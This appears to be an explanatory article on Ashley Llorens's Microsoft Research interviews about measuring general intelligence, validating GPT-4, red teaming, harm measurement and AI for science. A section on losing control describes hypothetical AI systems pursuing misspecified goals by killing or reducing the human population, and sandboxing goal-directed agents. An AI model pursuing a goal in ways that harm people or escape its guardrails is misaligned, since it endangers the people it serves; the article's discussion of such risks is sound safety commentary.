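Llorens gave his own definition of general intelligence in March 2024, while interviewing Ida Momennejad, who works on both AI and neuroscience at MSR. He meant abilities such as reasoning and problem-solving that a system can apply to many tasks, including ones nobody explicitly trained it for. This standard is looser than the one he gave LeDuc, since a chatbot could meet it without having a body or teaming up with anyone.

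In the same introduction, which Microsoft Research published with the full conversation, he said that humanity is "not very good at measuring general intelligence, especially in machines". He had already asked Bubeck what researchers should do once tests like the bar exam became too easy. Bubeck suggested looking for new knowledge, such as proofs of theorems that no human could prove, which GPT-4 couldn't produce.

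AI has since contributed to new mathematics, but the argument continues. In a 2026 episode of Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* that covered recent AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

Momennejad was more sceptical than Llorens about general intelligence. She doubted that one system, trained in one go, could solve every kind of problem. She preferred to identify the components of intelligence and build agents that combine them, "a little bit like putting Lego pieces together".

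Her experiments gave her reasons for caution. She and her colleagues gave eight language models descriptions of rooms linked by doors, or of friends who could pass on messages, and asked them to find routes, shortcuts and detours. GPT-4 did best by far, but every model sometimes invented connections that didn't exist. The models also struggled more with a branching layout of six or seven rooms than with a simple layout of 15.

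Llorens asked whether people would find these tasks easy. The question matters because a task that nobody can do can't show that machines lack a human ability. Momennejad replied that people do better at some of the tasks than others but can solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. GPT-4 solved the three-disk version at most 10% of the time.

Momennejad's team raised that score to about 70% by giving separate calls to GPT-4 different jobs, such as proposing a move, predicting its result and checking for errors. They based the jobs on functions of the brain's prefrontal cortex. The experiment gives some support to both views, because GPT-4 had more ability than it showed in the first test but needed a structure around it to use that ability. The scores are little evidence of what today's models can do. Llorens called Momennejad's plans for further research "a compelling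 vision" but didn't say whether she had changed his mind.

### Passing the exam is not enough

Llorens's best argument in the series is about testing. In March, Microsoft Research (2023) released his conversation with Peter Lee, then its head. Lee, who was studying GPT-4's uses in medicine, compared validating the model to validating a doctor's "brain in a box".

Llorens pointed out that GPT-4 isn't a human brain. A machine can earn the same mark as a doctor on a licensing exam and still be unfit for the job, because the exam tests knowledge and the examiners assume many other things about any human candidate. For example, as Bubeck had noted about job interviews, nobody checks whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, but GPT-4 started every session afresh.

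This continues his work on assurance at APL, where he helped organise workshops on when people can trust an autonomous system. He told Lee that research on testing and assurance would be "at least as interesting" as creating the models. He also thought the frameworks then being developed for AI were still catching up with the previous generation of systems and weren't yet properly aimed at the new one.

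Lee concluded that it would be a mistake for regulators to impose rules on GPT-4 in medicine at that stage, and that the medical community should write guidelines for the people using it. Llorens neither agreed nor disagreed. His own point could support either side. If nobody knows how to validate a system, regulators might wait for better methods before imposing rules, or they might keep the system away from patients until those methods exist.

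With Kamar, he distinguished between a model, a program learned from data, and the system that a company builds around it and releases. Developers can reduce some of a model's weaknesses at the system level, for instance by giving it search results to draw on and having it cite sources that users can check.

Testing such a system is still hard. Kamar told him that the traditional method of holding back some data for testing no longer worked for generative models. Her team had GPT-4 simulate conversations and look for false statements. People checked the results, concentrating on high-stakes subjects such as health.

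Awadallah told Llorens that models could be better at criticising an answer than at producing one. Llorens's explanation was that it is hard to describe a task fully in a prompt, and the best description a person can give is their own attempt at it. A model that is shown the attempt has much more information about what the person wants, so it may judge the work better than its author can. This plausibly explains why AI is useful for reviewing a person's draft. It doesn't explain Awadallah's main example, in which GPT-4 found bugs in its own code, because that code contained no new information about what the user wanted. GPT-4 more likely found the bugs because mistakes are often easier to spot than to avoid.

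### Everyday harms

Llorens discussed harmful content most in September 2023, when he interviewed Hanna Wallach, a researcher at Microsoft Research who had worked on the launch of Bing Chat, Microsoft's first major product built on GPT-4. He began by asking how to make such a chatbot safe "for, say, a child to interact with".

Llorens thought that finding possible harms was only a start. He said that red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, had become more important, but that developers also need to know how common and severe the harms are across many conversations. For example, an insult that a tester gets out of a chatbot after a hundred attempts is a smaller problem than one that appears in every tenth ordinary chat.

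In an interview available from Microsoft Research, Wallach agreed and explained how her team measured harms. They wrote question templates that might draw out stereotypes or demeaning remarks, and filled the gaps with different groups and accusations. They then asked the system these questions and judged its replies. To do this at scale, they turned their guidelines for human experts into instructions for GPT-4 and revised them until its judgments matched the experts' often enough.

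Llorens also asked what should happen when an individual user's preferences conflict with society's values. Wallach said the developer has to decide what a product may do and state it clearly, but admitted that this answer was unsatisfying. This approach leaves a company to settle questions its users disagree on. Llorens moved on without giving his own answer.

The specific remedies in the conversation came from Wallach and included filtering harmful material, giving the model standing instructions, training it on human preferences, and warning users that it can be wrong. She said developers could also delay or cancel a release. Llorens didn't say when he would do either.

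Llorens told Awadallah that a paper on an object-recognition program a decade earlier would not have included a safety evaluation, but Awadallah's paper on Orca, a small model trained on GPT-4's explanations, did. Awadallah said such checks were "the least we can do", because researchers keep discovering new abilities in these models after building them. His team had tested only truthfulness and toxicity, and he said much more was needed.

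### Could people lose control?

Llorens has discussed catastrophic risk, mostly before he joined Microsoft. In his interview with The Pew Charitable Trusts, he compared a powerful learning machine to a genie that grants the wish you made instead of the one you meant. If told to end world hunger efficiently, it might kill everybody, because then nobody would be hungry. He said that the more abstract the goal, the more people have to worry about this. He described research on the problem as an emerging interest at APL.

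His *Trend* essay used a similar example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, about a superintelligent system that stops climate change by reducing the human population. Llorens thought AI that powerful was a long way off, "if it's even possible", but he still called for a theoretical foundation for specifying goals correctly.

He ended the essay by saying that if machines one day no longer need people to teach them complex tasks, people may still have to teach them human values and long-term goals, and "a task that important is one we should never automate". He didn't explain what would count as automating it. Wallach's team, for example, wrote the rules about harmful content themselves but had GPT-4 do some of the judging. Llorens raised no objection when she described this.

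He returned to the subject briefly with Bubeck in 2023. Bubeck had suggested letting AI systems run their own experiments, but worried about what might happen if those included running code or using the internet. Llorens said that once a system shows goal-oriented behaviour, it needs "serious sandboxing or alignment or other kinds of guardrails", but he didn't say which guardrails would be enough. Sandboxing means confining a program so that it can't affect anything outside.

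His main concern has been a machine that pursues the wrong goal because people described it badly. He did not take up loss of control in his conversations with Lee, Kamar, Wallach, Awadallah, Bishop or Momennejad, even though Kamar talked about agents that would act on people's behalf. He also did not discuss in these interviews whether a machine might hide its aims, or how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

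### Models that speak "the language of nature"

Llorens discussed AI for science most fully in an episode that Microsoft Research released on December 18, 2023. He spoke with Chris Bishop, a physicist by training who led Microsoft's AI for Science team, and described the team's work as creating models that are fluent "not in human language but in the language of nature".

Llorens asked whether a single model could capture all of nature as "one wildly complex statistical distribution". Such a distribution describes how likely different patterns are, as a language model does for words. Bishop wasn't sure one tool would do everything. He imagined a scientist talking to an AI assistant that could use specialised programs, such as one that predicts a molecule's properties, or even automated laboratories.

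They also discussed how much knowledge researchers should build into a model. Building in knowledge is one of the approaches in Llorens's 2020 essay. Bishop said that every model needs some built-in assumptions, but that language models now learn most of what they know from data. Science is different, because the data can be scarce and some laws are very reliable. A molecule's energy in a vacuum doesn't depend on which way the molecule is facing, so researchers can build that rule into the model instead of training the model to learn it.

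Llorens asked, "somewhat provocatively", whether building today's physics into a model might stop it from discovering new physics. According to Microsoft Research's transcript, Bishop thought this was not a problem for the basic laws in areas such as drug and materials design, where scientists have good reason to trust those laws. He saw more room for discovery in larger systems, where nobody can solve the exact equations and scientists rely on approximations.
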